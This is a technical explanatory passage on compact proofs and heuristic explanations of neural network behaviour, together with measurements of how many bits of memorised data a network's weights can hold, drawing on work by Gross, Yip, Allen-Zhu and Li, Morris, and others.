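We can learn little from functions built from pseudorandom generators about how long proofs are for networks that people train. Gross and colleagues were the first to measure these lengths directly. They wrote 102 proof strategies, each a different way to calculate a lower bound on accuracy, and ran them on all 151 largest-of-four transformers. They estimated a proof's length by counting its floating-point operations. When a strategy decomposed a matrix, they counted only the operations needed to check the decomposition.

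### From brute force to shorter proofs

The attention head gives each of the four numbers a score, and a number's weight grows exponentially with its score. The score rises by about 1.24 when the number rises by 1, so a number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller. The largest number therefore usually gets most of the weight, and the network copies it to the output. Copying fails for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four are that small, as in about one sequence in 7,000. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When Gross and colleagues removed its effect on attention, the average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

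The proofs use progressively more of this mechanism. These are averages over the 151 networks, with operations and dimensions rounded to powers of two:

| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.92% | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, rank-one attention | 2^22 | 67.5% | 2^12 |
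| The same, without multiplying out the attention matrices | 2^21 | 31.6% | 2^12 |

The computation needed for the cubic proof grows with the cube of the number of possible values, here 64. The proof relies on the head computing a weighted average. For example, if the network answers 50 for 12, 12, 50, 7, for 40, 40, 50, 7 and for a few similar sequences, it must also answer 50 for 12, 40, 50, 7. The checker therefore needs to consider only sequences with at most three different values, namely the largest number, the last number and one other. It also uses the worst case for their order. That leaves on the order of a million cases instead of 16.8 million.

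Most of the cubic proof's saving comes from doing less work per case. The checker multiplies the weights into five lookup tables once, including one with the attention score for every pair of numbers, and then combines their entries. A brute-force proof could use the same lookup tables and take roughly 2^34 operations, without any knowledge of what the network learned. The cubic proof is about 500 times shorter than that version and four million times shorter than the brute-force proof in the table.

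The 2^47 figure may also be too high. A post accompanying the paper gives 2^40, which matches counting one multiplication and one addition per parameter at each of the four positions.

The advantage over brute force grows quickly as inputs get longer. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks on sequences of five, ten and twenty numbers. For sequences of twenty numbers, brute force would take about 2^148 operations, or 2^70 times as many as training the language model GPT-3. The cubic proof takes 2^29 operations, runs in under two minutes and certifies an average accuracy of 88.4%. The truth table has 2^91 times as many rows as this proof has operations.

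### Attention to a single number

The sub-cubic proofs avoid checking every combination of three values. They rely on the head putting nearly all its attention on one number when that number exceeds the rest by a large enough margin.

In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, copying the largest number usually puts the right answer at least 7 points ahead of every other answer. A smaller number would typically add as many as 43 points to a wrong answer if it had the same weight as the largest. Its smaller weight reduces this to about 13 points if it is 1 below the largest, and to about 0.3 if it is 4 below. Once the gap between the largest number and the rest is wide enough, the checker can use the worst case for all the smaller numbers without checking what they are.

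The certificate lists the gap needed in each case. Finding these gaps may take longer than brute force, but the checker only has to confirm them. It counts a sequence as wrong if a smaller number lies within the gap, which happens for about 6.9% of sequences in this network.

The proof loses more accuracy by bounding parts of the network separately. Suppose one part contributes y points and another contributes −y, where y can be anything from 0 to 100. Their sum is always zero, but adding their separate worst cases, 0 and −100, gives −100. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving the average contribution from one part to the other before finding the worst cases. Without this step, the certified accuracy falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

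The attention scores form a table with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the head can attend to. In a rank-one table, every row is a multiple of the same row, so 128 numbers are enough to specify all 4,096 entries. The networks' tables are very close to rank one, since their strongest rank-one component is about 620 times as large as the next. That component depends almost entirely on the number attended to.

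This approximation makes the required computation grow more slowly with network size, but it saves none at this size. Part of the remaining computation comes from the copying step, which Gross and colleagues couldn't bound without multiplying out its matrices. The approximation does help explain why some networks have better bounds than others. The closer a network's table is to rank one, the higher its certified accuracy tends to be, though this accounts for only 41% of the variation even for the strategy with the clearest trend.

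### Unexplained dimensions

Gross and colleagues use "unexplained dimensionality" to measure how much of a network a proof leaves unexplained. It is the number of free parameters needed to describe the network's behaviour, assuming the structure used in the proof is correct.

A brute-force proof treats the network as an arbitrary assignment of 64 scores to each of 64^4 inputs, which gives 64^5, or 2^30, free parameters. This is the situation in the counting argument, with scores in place of answers. The cubic proof treats only its five tables as arbitrary. Three have 64 × 64 entries and two have 64 × 4, for a total of 12,800 free parameters, or about 2^14.

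That is more than the network's 8,320 parameters, because multiplying two narrow matrices can give a larger one. Unexplained dimensionality counts the values the checker has to go through one by one, so it is not a description length. Proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tend to be shorter, but Gross and colleagues call the evidence for this suggestive, and the sub-cubic proofs differ little on either measure.

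### Errors without structure

The attention table is the product of four matrices, and the shortest strategies never multiply them out. They remove the one or two strongest components from each matrix and handle those exactly, but must still bound the product of the four remainders.

In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, the entries of these remainders look like normally distributed noise and have little effect. Their product changes the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85, whereas raising a number by 1 raises its score by about 7 in the same units.

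A checker that doesn't multiply the matrices can't use the figure of 1.85. The best bound that Gross and colleagues could compute in time proportional to the number of parameters is 97, and a cruder method gives 2,732. An error of 97 could cancel the effect of a difference of 14 between two numbers, so the checker has to allow for the possibility that the network attends to 36 as much as to 50. The largest number exceeds every smaller one by at least 14 in only about 40% of sequences, which is why the certified accuracy drops so far.

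The bound is loose because each entry of a matrix product is a sum, here usually of 32 terms. If the terms all have size 1 and random signs, the sum is usually around 6 in size, but a checker that uses only their sizes must allow for a sum as large as 32. After three such multiplications, the bound can be about 180 times too large.

Gross and colleagues consider "compounding structureless errors" a key obstacle to short proofs. They speculate that there is often no short explanation of why small errors don't build up from layer to layer.

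### Replacing the remainder with noise

The counting argument may explain this problem, since noise has no short description. To help settle the question, Gross and colleagues replaced the entries of the four remainders with random values from the same distribution and measured the largest change in the difference between two scores. This maximum averaged 1.31 over 100 trials, with a standard deviation of 0.13.

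The real figure of 1.85 is about four standard deviations higher, so the remainders aren't pure noise, but their structure increases the error. Gross and colleagues suggest that training can leave more error for large numbers because a large maximum tends to exceed the next-largest number by more. The test gives no sign of a hidden mechanism that keeps the error small and could be used in a proof if a better interpretation found it. The error seems to be small simply because terms with random-looking signs mostly cancel.

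If the remainders are nearly random, the counting argument implies only that the checker has to read essentially all of their entries. Reading them takes little work, since the four matrices have only 6,144 entries in total. Most of the work is in computing the product of the matrices.

A checker that makes random choices can avoid even that, using a method Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s. The supplier sends the 64 × 64 product. The checker picks a column of 64 random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 and multiplies it by the supplied product, then separately by the four matrices in turn. If the supplied product is wrong, the two results agree with probability at most 1 in 1,000, ignoring rounding errors. This takes about 10,000 multiplications, while computing the product directly takes about 260,000. The checker can then find the largest error from the product.

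The structureless error in these networks therefore comes from worst-case reasoning, and the counting argument doesn't require it. Freivalds's method works because the product of the matrices is the same for every input. It doesn't carry over to a deeper network with ReLU neurons, where each input can activate a different set of neurons. For such a network, we may have to choose between a proof that runs the network on many inputs and one that gives a very loose bound.

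### Modular addition

The largest-of-four transformers have no ReLU neurons. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies networks with a single layer of 512 ReLU neurons. These networks add two numbers modulo 59, like hours on a 59-hour clock, so there are 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs.

The networks represent each number as a set of angles, which advance at different rates as the number increases. Let k be one of these rates. For inputs a and b, the neurons receive values that depend on the angle k(a + b)/2 and have to double it. Earlier researchers had confirmed that they do so by running the network on every input, which doesn't explain how. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron has its own phase φ, and that the neurons' combined contribution to the score of an answer c approximates the integral

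∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c))

where φ runs from −π to π. The result is largest when c is the correct sum. Each neuron supplies one rectangle in an approximation of the area under the curve.

To bound the error, Yip and colleagues split ReLU into a linear part, which is easy to handle, and an absolute value. The absolute-value curve never changes at a rate above 2, so the spacing of the rectangles limits the error. One pass over the neurons gives a bound that holds for every a, b and c. The number of steps in this part of the proof grows with 512 + 59, whereas running the neurons on every input takes at least 512 × 3,481 steps.

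For the four rates in the network Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the bound on the relative error is between 48% and 70%, while the actual error is between 3% and 5%. A bound of 100% would be worthless. Here too, the proof doesn't account for cancellation. Too many rectangles in one stretch of the curve partly make up for too few in the next, but they don't know how to compute this effect efficiently. Their bound also covers only how well the neurons approximate the integral, so it doesn't certify the network's accuracy.

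In 100 of the 151 trained networks, every neuron's main input and output rates match. The actual errors were below 10% in 82% of the cases checked in those networks. The median bound for these cases was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive bound.

According to Yip and colleagues, the information-theoretic limit is computation that grows with the number of parameters plus the number of inputs. Gross named the same target in his interview with Filan. The neuron layer receives 128 values and has 65,536 input weights. With 3,481 inputs, brute force grows with 65,536 × 3,481, or about 228 million, and the target grows with 65,536 + 3,481, or about 69,000.

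This limit holds only if the correct answers have no pattern. The sub-cubic proof for the network that finds the largest of four numbers takes one operation for every eight possible inputs. Its checker can use the definition of the maximum instead of a table of 16.8 million answers.

### Combining permutations

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that learn to combine two permutations. Five objects have 120 permutations, so the network has 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier papers had given different explanations of how such networks work.

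Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found a symmetry that both had missed. The weights are built around sets of points that the permutations move onto one another, such as five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four-dimensional space. In an idealised version of the network, the score of an answer z for inputs x and y depends only on the permutation x⁻¹zy⁻¹. When z is correct, this is always the permutation that leaves everything in place. A checker can therefore find out whether the idealised network is right on all 14,400 inputs by comparing 120 scores.

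The proof is complete once it includes a bound on the difference between the trained network and the idealised one, but it then runs only three times faster than brute force. It certifies at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, and the bound is lower for the others.

Using only the two earlier explanations, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues couldn't get any useful bound faster than brute force. Trying to prove something from an explanation can therefore expose gaps that are easy to miss when the explanation is plausible. *Evaluating Explanations* recommends using compact proofs to find such gaps, whatever method produced the explanation.

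### Proofs from learned features

Researchers had to work out each of these proofs by hand for a particular task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* presents a procedure that could apply to many models. A crosscoder is a second network trained to reconstruct a model's internal values at several layers from one shared list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The proof compares the model with this reconstruction layer by layer. If the two differ by at most ε after one layer, they differ by at most

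K × ε + t

after the next, where K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference and t is the additional error from that layer. If K is 3, an initial error can grow 59,049-fold over ten layers even if t is always zero.

The main experiments use a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The bound for the whole model is vacuous, but single layers of neurons have useful bounds. The proof uses only the strongest feature acting on each neuron, and leaving out the others accounts for part of t. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for about 30% of the combined size of the features' contributions to a neuron. An extra penalty during training can raise this to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction quality.

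With a moderate penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in the middle layer retains 63% of the full reconstruction's performance, compared with 10% without the penalty. The penalty makes each layer easier to bound but doesn't stop errors from growing between layers.

### Explanations that aren't proofs

To deal with structureless error, the Alignment Research Center, which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, is looking for explanations that don't have to be proofs. Gross and colleagues also suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of the typical case.

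A heuristic explanation treats quantities as independent until someone points out a relation between them. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out this approach in 2022. For the four remainders, it means treating their entries as independent noise, which gives an estimated error of about 1.31 in the test with random values. The true error is 1.85, so the estimate is about 30% too low, but it is far more informative than a guaranteed bound of 97.

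The centre proposes to judge such explanations by surprise accounting, which adds the surprise in the explanation itself to the surprise that remains in the network's behaviour after one accepts the explanation. Surprise is measured in bits, and an event with probability 2^(−b) carries b bits. A better explanation has a lower total.

Suppose a network answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. Guessing would achieve this with probability 2^(−1,000), so without an explanation the answers carry 1,000 bits of surprise. If 200 bits are enough to specify a circuit in the weights that makes the correct answers nearly certain, the total length of the explanation plus the remaining surprise falls to about 200 bits. But if the answers follow no pattern and the network has memorised them, specifying each stored answer takes about one bit, and the total stays near 1,000. Incompressible answers therefore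 take many bits to explain even when no proof is required.

Under this scheme, noise that cancels needs no explanation, because independence already predicts this. That removes the main difficulty in the proofs by Gross and colleagues, but the result is no longer guaranteed. The real remainders were four standard deviations from the prediction, and a network with a rare, deliberately hidden failure could contain the kind of relation that the explanation leaves out.

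### Estimating random networks

The centre's method for random networks, by Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, uses the weights of one particular network to estimate its average output over normally distributed inputs. Sampling needs about 1/ε² forward passes to reach a typical error of ε. With n neurons in each layer, each pass takes about n² steps, so sampling takes about n²/ε² steps in total. Their fastest algorithm takes about n/ε² steps, a factor of n fewer.

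The algorithm tracks the distribution of the neurons' values from layer to layer without running any inputs through the network. It describes the distribution by its averages, covariances and, for greater precision, further quantities that measure how far it is from normal. It can calculate exactly how multiplying by the weights changes these quantities. For the activation function, such as ReLU, it approximates the change using the first few terms of a series. The omitted terms become small as the network gets wider.

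The theorem covers networks of fixed depth whose activation functions are polynomials, and the factor of n applies when the required error is about 1/n or smaller. It bounds the error averaged over random weights, so the estimate for any one network could be far off. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the algorithms beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Their advantage is larger for estimating the probability of rare outputs, which a random sample seldom includes.

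These networks have 327,680 random weights, which almost certainly have no description much shorter than a plain list. The functions they compute are not random in the same way, because every output depends on the same weights, whereas the rows of a random truth table are independent. In a wide network, a few statistics are enough to estimate the average output.

Training can create relations between the weights that these statistics don't capture, and the theorem doesn't cover trained networks. As a first step, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues used their estimates to train one network to imitate a random network of a different width.

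## Random labels and memorised facts

The largest of four numbers, a modular sum and a product of permutations all follow short rules, and a proof about a network that computes one of them can use that rule. Researchers have also trained networks on random answers, which follow no rule, so the network's behaviour on them is incompressible by construction.

### Images with random labels

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs, with 50,000 training images in ten classes such as cats and trucks. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every label with a random class and trained ordinary image classifiers on the result. A small version of the Inception network, with 1,649,402 parameters, learned all 50,000 random labels. On new images it was right 9.78% of the time, no better than guessing. The same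 network trained the same way on the true labels also got every training image right, but was right on about 86% of new images.

Training on random labels needed no change to the settings and took only a small factor longer. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, another Inception network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels from 1,000 classes. *Towards Quantifying Intrinsic Generalization of Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) reports the same contrast for networks trained on only 1,000 handwritten digits, with a validation accuracy of about 90% for real labels and 10% for random ones. These results mattered because any limit on what these networks could fit was too high to explain good performance on new data, and many theories relied on such a limit.

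A random choice among ten classes carries log2(10) = 3.32 bits, so the 50,000 labels carry about 166,000 bits. The weights of the Inception network take up 52.8 million bits at 32 bits each, 318 times as many. The list of labels is a complete account of what this network does on its training images. Almost no list of random labels has a much shorter description, but even here the size of the network is a poor guide to the length of the explanation.

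The list assumes that the reader has the images in a fixed order, and it doesn't cover any other image. Someone who has the list, the images, the training program and its random seed could rerun the training and, if the program is deterministic, get exactly the same weights. The programme, seed and labels therefore describe the network's function on every possible image in far fewer than 52.8 million bits to a reader who already has the images, though using that description takes a whole training run.

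Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the labels, and the networks again fitted every label. If each label has a 20% chance of being redrawn, about 18% of the labels end up wrong. A reader who knows the true labels would need about 62,500 bits to learn which labels are wrong and what they were changed to.

A network can also store random labels in an orderly way. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n different inputs of d numbers each. The first d weights give each input a different position on a line. The network has one neuron per input, with its threshold just before that input's position, so the neuron outputs zero for every earlier input. One can then choose the output weights in order along the line, setting each to produce the right label for its input without changing the network's output for earlier inputs.

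For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072 and the network has 103,072 parameters. Brute force takes about 5.2 billion steps. A checker can instead calculate the 50,000 positions, sort them, and keep a running total while moving along the line. Calculating the positions is nearly all of the work, and takes 154 million multiplications, one for each number in the images.

### Counting the bits in the weights

It is hard to tell how much real data a network has stored. If a language model predicts a sentence well, its weights may contain that sentence or only a good knowledge of English. Random data removes this ambiguity, because we know exactly how many bits it contains.

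The reasoning is the same as in Suzuki and Wang's proof, with the weights in place of the explanation. If a network gives a random dataset of H bits the probability p, the weights and a code of about −log2(p) bits together reproduce the data. The weights must therefore hold at least about

H − (−log2(p))

bits of information about the data. If the network predicts a 1,000-bit dataset with probability 2^(−300), for example, its weights hold about 700 bits of it.

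The data has to be random for this to work. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, point out that a designer could build any fixed dataset into a network's architecture, so that the network reproduces it without any trainable weights. Drawing the data at random after fixing the architecture rules this out.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used this method to measure the capacity of small transformers with the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model. They trained networks with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters for a million steps on sequences of 64 random tokens, the units of text that a language model reads. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits and a sequence carried 704.

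Each network memorised small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the number of bits it memorised rose to a plateau, which Morris and colleagues take as the network's capacity. A network with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25.1 million bits, or about 35,700 complete sequences. Across all networks, capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the size of each weight added only about 9%. Morris and colleagues' headline figure is 3.6 bits per parameter.

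This is a lower bound on what the weights can hold, because training may not find the best setting. The plateau suggests that longer training wouldn't add much in these experiments, but a different training method might.

The measured capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter makes some of the earlier limits more realistic. By counting alone, a network needs at least 31,250 parameters of 32 bits to store a million random yes-or-no answers. At the measured capacity, it needs about 278,000. The counting limit for the largest-of-four transformers was random answers on at most 44,000 inputs, but at the measured capacity they would reproduce only about 5,000.

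### Why the measurements differ

Allen-Zhu and Li had estimated a year earlier that language models store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. They invented up to 20 million people, each with a random name, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and trained networks on short English biographies of them. Each person's details, excluding the name, carry 47.6 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li used the probabilities a network gave to the names and details to calculate how many of these bits it had learned.

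When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best networks stored between 2 and 2.3 bits per parameter. With 100 appearances per fact, they stored about 1 bit per parameter, and making seven eighths of the training text irrelevant reduced the capacity for useful facts by a further factor of 20.

The figures of 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter are compatible, since both are lower bounds and they measure different things. Allen-Zhu and Li count only the facts, although their networks also had to learn the sentences around them, while Morris and colleagues count every token. Morris and colleagues also trained for much longer relative to the amount of data. A million steps of 2,048 sequences amount to about 57,000 passes over a dataset of 35,700 sequences. Allen-Zhu and Li used quantisation, which means storing each weight in fewer bits, only as a later test, although Morris and colleagues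 describe the earlier figure as an estimate from it. Reducing the weights to 8 bits hardly affected the stored facts, while reducing them to 4 bits left about 0.7 bits per parameter.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the experiment with random tokens and got a similar result when they trained all the weights of a small model. They mainly studied LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, used random labels on short inputs instead and found a much lower capacity.

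| Experiment | Data | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 appearances | Invented biographies | 2 to 2.3 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 appearances | Invented biographies | about 1 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random token sequences | 3.51 to 3.83 |
| Tan and colleagues, all weights | Random token sequences | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues, LoRA adapters on a small model | Random token sequences | 2.0 to 3.4 |
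| Song and Ye, two-layer transformers | Random labels | 0.785 |

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats 2 to 4 bits per parameter as the usual range, but Song and Ye's figure is well below it. Their set-up differs from the others in too many ways to isolate the cause. Tan and colleagues show how much set-up details can matter. In their replication, extending training from 16,000 to 256,000 steps raised the full model's capacity from 3.04 to 3.95 bits per parameter. An adapter on a frozen network with random weights stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the network's output scores were too small to give any token a probability above about 2%. Adding one trainable number to multiply the scores raised the adapter's capacity to 3.23 bits per parameter.

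The training method also affects what a network stores. Tan and colleagues planted random two-digit secrets in the training records for a task. An adapter trained directly on the correct answers stored 92% of the bits in the secrets. An adapter trained by rewarding the network's own correct answers stored none, because the network rarely or never produced a secret by chance.

A network with enough capacity to memorise its training data doesn't always do so. Song and Ye trained transformers to divide numbers modulo a prime. For the prime 113, a list of the training answers takes about 43,300 bits. At 0.785 bits per parameter, storing that list would fill a network of about 55,000 parameters. The smallest networks that solved the task were slightly smaller than this, so training had found something more compact than the list. Many networks with room for the whole list also learned to divide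 without first memorising the answers.

Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorising the data and learning the rule. In their experiments, the time needed to memorise random labels depended mainly on how much of the network's capacity the labels filled. Their fitted formula gives about 37 passes over the data when the labels fill a tenth of the capacity and about 3,100 when they fill half. Larger networks therefore memorise the same data faster and are more likely to do so before they find the rule.

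### The case against intermediate steps

Interpretability researchers look for meaningful intermediate steps, such as the angles in the modular addition networks. In December 2023, Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind argued in a series of posts called *Fact Finding* that pure memorisation has no such steps. Their argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of feature. A microfeature, such as "this is Michael Jordan", applies to one example or a few closely related ones, while a macrofeature, such as "the first name is George", applies to many.

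In a pure memorisation task, the known answers don't help anyone guess a new one, apart from showing how common each answer is, so no macrofeature of the inputs can help predict the answer. A network could still represent macrofeatures that are irrelevant to the answer, but the task doesn't require them. Google DeepMind concludes that the intermediate values that matter are only combinations of microfeatures, with no simpler interpretation. A neuron might output 3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge and some other number for each of the other athletes. One can write these values as a table, and the network's output as a sum of such tables, but this only lists what the network does in another form.

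The argument shows that there is nothing to discover about athletes in the intermediate steps, but those steps may still make sense. In Zhang and colleagues' construction, the intermediate value is a position on a line. This tells us nothing about what is in an image, but the whole method is easy to follow and leads to a quick check. The posts allow for this possibility and suggest looking for structure in how a network organises its lookups. But a network could organise them in a great many ways, and there is no particular reason for training to produce one that people can understand.

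### Athletes in a language model

The team tested these ideas on Pythia 2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters. Using 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football, they found that five of the model's layers, with about 50,000 neurons in total, look up the sport from the athlete's name. A simplified version with just these layers gave the correct sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

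The simplest hypothesis was that individual neurons recognise a full name and then output everything the model knows about that person. Google DeepMind rejected it after several tests:

- Blocking the connections between the five layers made the answers worse, so the layers build on one another's results.
- For nine facts about Michael Jordan, the neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not the ones that mattered for another.
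- In neurons that feed directly into the answer, typically only about 23% of the response to a particular combination of first name and surname arose in the neuron itself. The rest came from earlier layers.

A second hypothesis was that the early layers scramble each name into an unrelated code and the later layers look up the code. Scrambling would help because the five layers receive the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname, which limits the combinations a single neuron can pick out. Suppose a neuron should respond to the basketball players Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, and that Michael, Jordan, Tim and Duncan contribute m, j, t and d to its input. If m + j and t + d are both above the neuron's threshold, all four add up to more than twice the threshold. So m + d or t + j must also be above it, and the neuron also responds to Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. A single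 threshold neuron can't compute parity for the same reason.

The early layers partly break up this sum, but they don't simply scramble it. A simple classifier could already predict the sport from their outputs, and its accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer. If the early layers only scrambled the names, its accuracy would have stayed at chance until the lookup began. The team also found a neuron in one of the later layers that responds more to a random baseball player than to a random athlete from another sport 89% of the time.

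So the model has intermediate values with some meaning, such as "probably baseball", but these are partial versions of the answer and don't explain how the model gets from a name to a sport. The team considered their attempt to work that out mostly a failure. That failure fits their argument but is weak evidence for it, since they may have missed an understandable method.

The task was only partly memorisation, because the last part of a name alone gives some information about the sport. The team suspects that the model also uses links between sports and the cultural origin of names. They call such tasks "memorisation with rules of thumb". English plurals are another example, since adding "s" usually works but one has to memorise exceptions such as "children".

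Later work has found structure around the lookup but has not explained how a trained model performs the lookup itself. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" and found that several independent mechanisms contribute to the answer and that their contributions add up. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) present a recipe for building layers of neurons that hold a chosen set of facts, with no retraining, but a trained network may store its facts differently.

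It isn't clear which parts of a network have to store the facts. Allen-Zhu and Li removed all the ordinary neuron layers from their transformers, leaving the attention layers, and capacity per parameter stayed about the same when each fact appeared 1,000 times. It fell by a factor of more than 1.5 when each fact appeared 100 times. Tan and colleagues found that adapters on the neuron layers stored about 50% more than equally large adapters on the attention layers.

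### A thousand names and sports

Suppose a network has learned which of three sports each of 1,000 athletes plays, and the sports are equally common and unrelated to the athletes' names. Each athlete's sport carries log2(3) = 1.585 bits. If the checker already has the names in a fixed order, listing all the sports takes 1,585 bits, or about 200 bytes. A certificate that the network gets every sport right must include these bits unless the checker already has them.

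The claim so far doesn't cover any other names. Suppose there are 1,000 possible first names and 1,000 possible surnames, and the network should also answer "unknown" for the other 999,000 combinations. The certificate must also specify which 1,000 names are on the list, which takes about 11,400 bits, seven times as many as specifying their sports does. If the network may wrongly give a sport for 1% of the other names, specifying the list takes only about 6,600 bits.

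Shared structure can shorten the list of sports. Suppose the spelling of a name suggests a sport, and the suggestion is right for 60% of the athletes, with the errors split evenly between the other two sports. The certificate can then state the rule and correct its mistakes:

| Rule | Bits for the sports, not counting the rule |
|---|---|
| None | 1,585 |
| Right for 60% | 1,371 |
| Right for 90% | 569 |

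The 60% rule saves 214 bits, but stating it also takes bits, and 214 bits hold only about 27 characters of text. For a million athletes, the same rule would save 214,000 bits and would easily be worth stating. Among the original 1,000 athletes, the 90% rule leaves 100 exceptions. Specifying which athletes they are takes 469 bits, and specifying their sports takes another 100. If these exceptions follow no further pattern, they can't be described in fewer bits.

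Nationality could help in the same way if the checker already has it. If the certificate has to list 1,000 nationalities as well, it will probably get longer. Facts that the network has to memorise anyway can save more. If the claim also covers each athlete's team, and there are 90 teams, listing the teams takes about 6,500 bits. Each team plays only one sport, so the certificate can replace the list of athletes' sports with a short list of which sport each team plays.

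The certificate has to list the pairs and also help the checker connect them to the weights. In Pythia, each of the 50,000 neurons has 2,560 input weights and 2,560 output weights, for a total of 256 million. At 3.6 bits per parameter, about 440 parameters could store the 1,585 bits, so the sports take up only a tiny part of these layers' capacity. Running the five layers on 1,000 names takes about 256 billion multiplications, or a little over four minutes at a billion steps a second.

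A checker that makes random choices can do this much faster, without an explanation of how the lookup works. The supplier sends a certificate containing the intermediate values for all 1,000 names, about 63 million numbers, which is far longer than the list of sports. For each weight matrix, the values for all the names form one matrix product, which the checker can test with Freivalds's method. The checker applies the activation functions itself. Ignoring rounding, this takes about 380 million multiplications, some 670 times fewer than running the layers.

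The spelling rule doesn't reduce this work by itself, because the network may have memorised every athlete separately and never use the rule. To save computation, the certificate would have to show that the weights apply the rule to many names at once and that nothing else in the network overrides it. The checker would still have to confirm each exception separately.

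## How much of a trained model's behaviour is incompressible

A language model's weights and the program that runs them fully describe the model's behaviour. In a model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters, the weights take up 16 gigabytes, so the shortest exact description of its behaviour can't be much longer than that. The experiments on random text suggest that training can store only about 3.6 bits of data per parameter, or 3.6 gigabytes for this model.

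If the model reads contexts of 8,192 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000, its truth table has 128,000^8,192 rows, or about 10^41,838, counting only full-length contexts. At 17 bits per token, 16 gigabytes can hold arbitrary next tokens for at most about 7.5 billion of these contexts.

### Rows, questions and bits

The share of a model's behaviour that is incompressible depends on whether it is measured as a share of possible questions, of the bits needed to describe the behaviour, or of the questions people ask. Suppose a model can add any two whole numbers below a million and has also memorised a million yes-or-no answers that follow no pattern. Suppose also that a program for addition takes 1,000 bits, and that 30% of the questions people ask are about the memorised answers.

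| Measure | Memorised share |
|---|---|
| Rows of the truth table | 0.0001% |
| Questions people ask | 30% |
| Bits in the description | 99.9% |

Memorised answers fill practically none of the rows in a real language model's truth table, however much the model has memorised. The share of users' questions that draw on those answers depends on who uses the model and what for.

The share of bits that is incompressible needs more care, because the shortest description of anything is itself incompressible; otherwise it could be shortened further. If no shorter addition program exists, the program's 1,000 bits are as incompressible as the million answers. It is more useful to compare the length of the shortest description with that of the weights, and to count how many of the description's bits record isolated facts.

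These are all questions about descriptions, not about how much work it takes to check that the weights match them.

### Random weights and simple functions

A large language model has far too few weights to compute a typical function, but on a small enough task a network can have enough weights for any truth table. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) describes a network with 7 input bits, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and about 2,000 parameters. At 32 bits each, the parameters take up about 500 times as many bits as the 128-bit truth table. Valle Pérez and colleagues checked that the network can compute almost all of the 2^128 possible functions.

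They set the weights at random, up to 10 billion times, and counted how often each function came up. Some functions came up repeatedly. If all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing any of them twice would be less than one in 10^18. The r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(88.7 × r), or about 1.1% for the most common one. Extending this formula to the rarest function gives a range of 39 orders of magnitude, although a sample of 10 billion can cover at most ten of them.

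The common functions were all simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured this by Lempel-Ziv complexity, which depends on how many different pieces a compression program needs to rebuild the truth table. Their theory predicts that a function with complexity K has a probability of at most

2^(−aK + b)

where a and b depend on the network. The theory doesn't prove that networks are biased. It says only that if there is a strong bias, it must favour simple functions. It also allows some simple functions to be rare.

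Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, proved that there is a bias in the simplest case, a single neuron that outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs is positive. Suppose it has two inputs and its weights have sizes 3 and 1. There are four ways to choose their signs:

| Weights | Inputs with output 1 | Number of 1s |
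|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | 01, 10, 11 | 3 |
| 3, −1 | 10, 11 | 2 |
| −3, 1 | 01 | 1 |
| −3, −1 | none | 0 |

Each choice gives a different number of 1s. Likewise, with n inputs, the 2^n choices of sign give every number from 0 to 2^n − 1 exactly once. If each weight is as likely to be positive as negative, all these numbers are equally likely.

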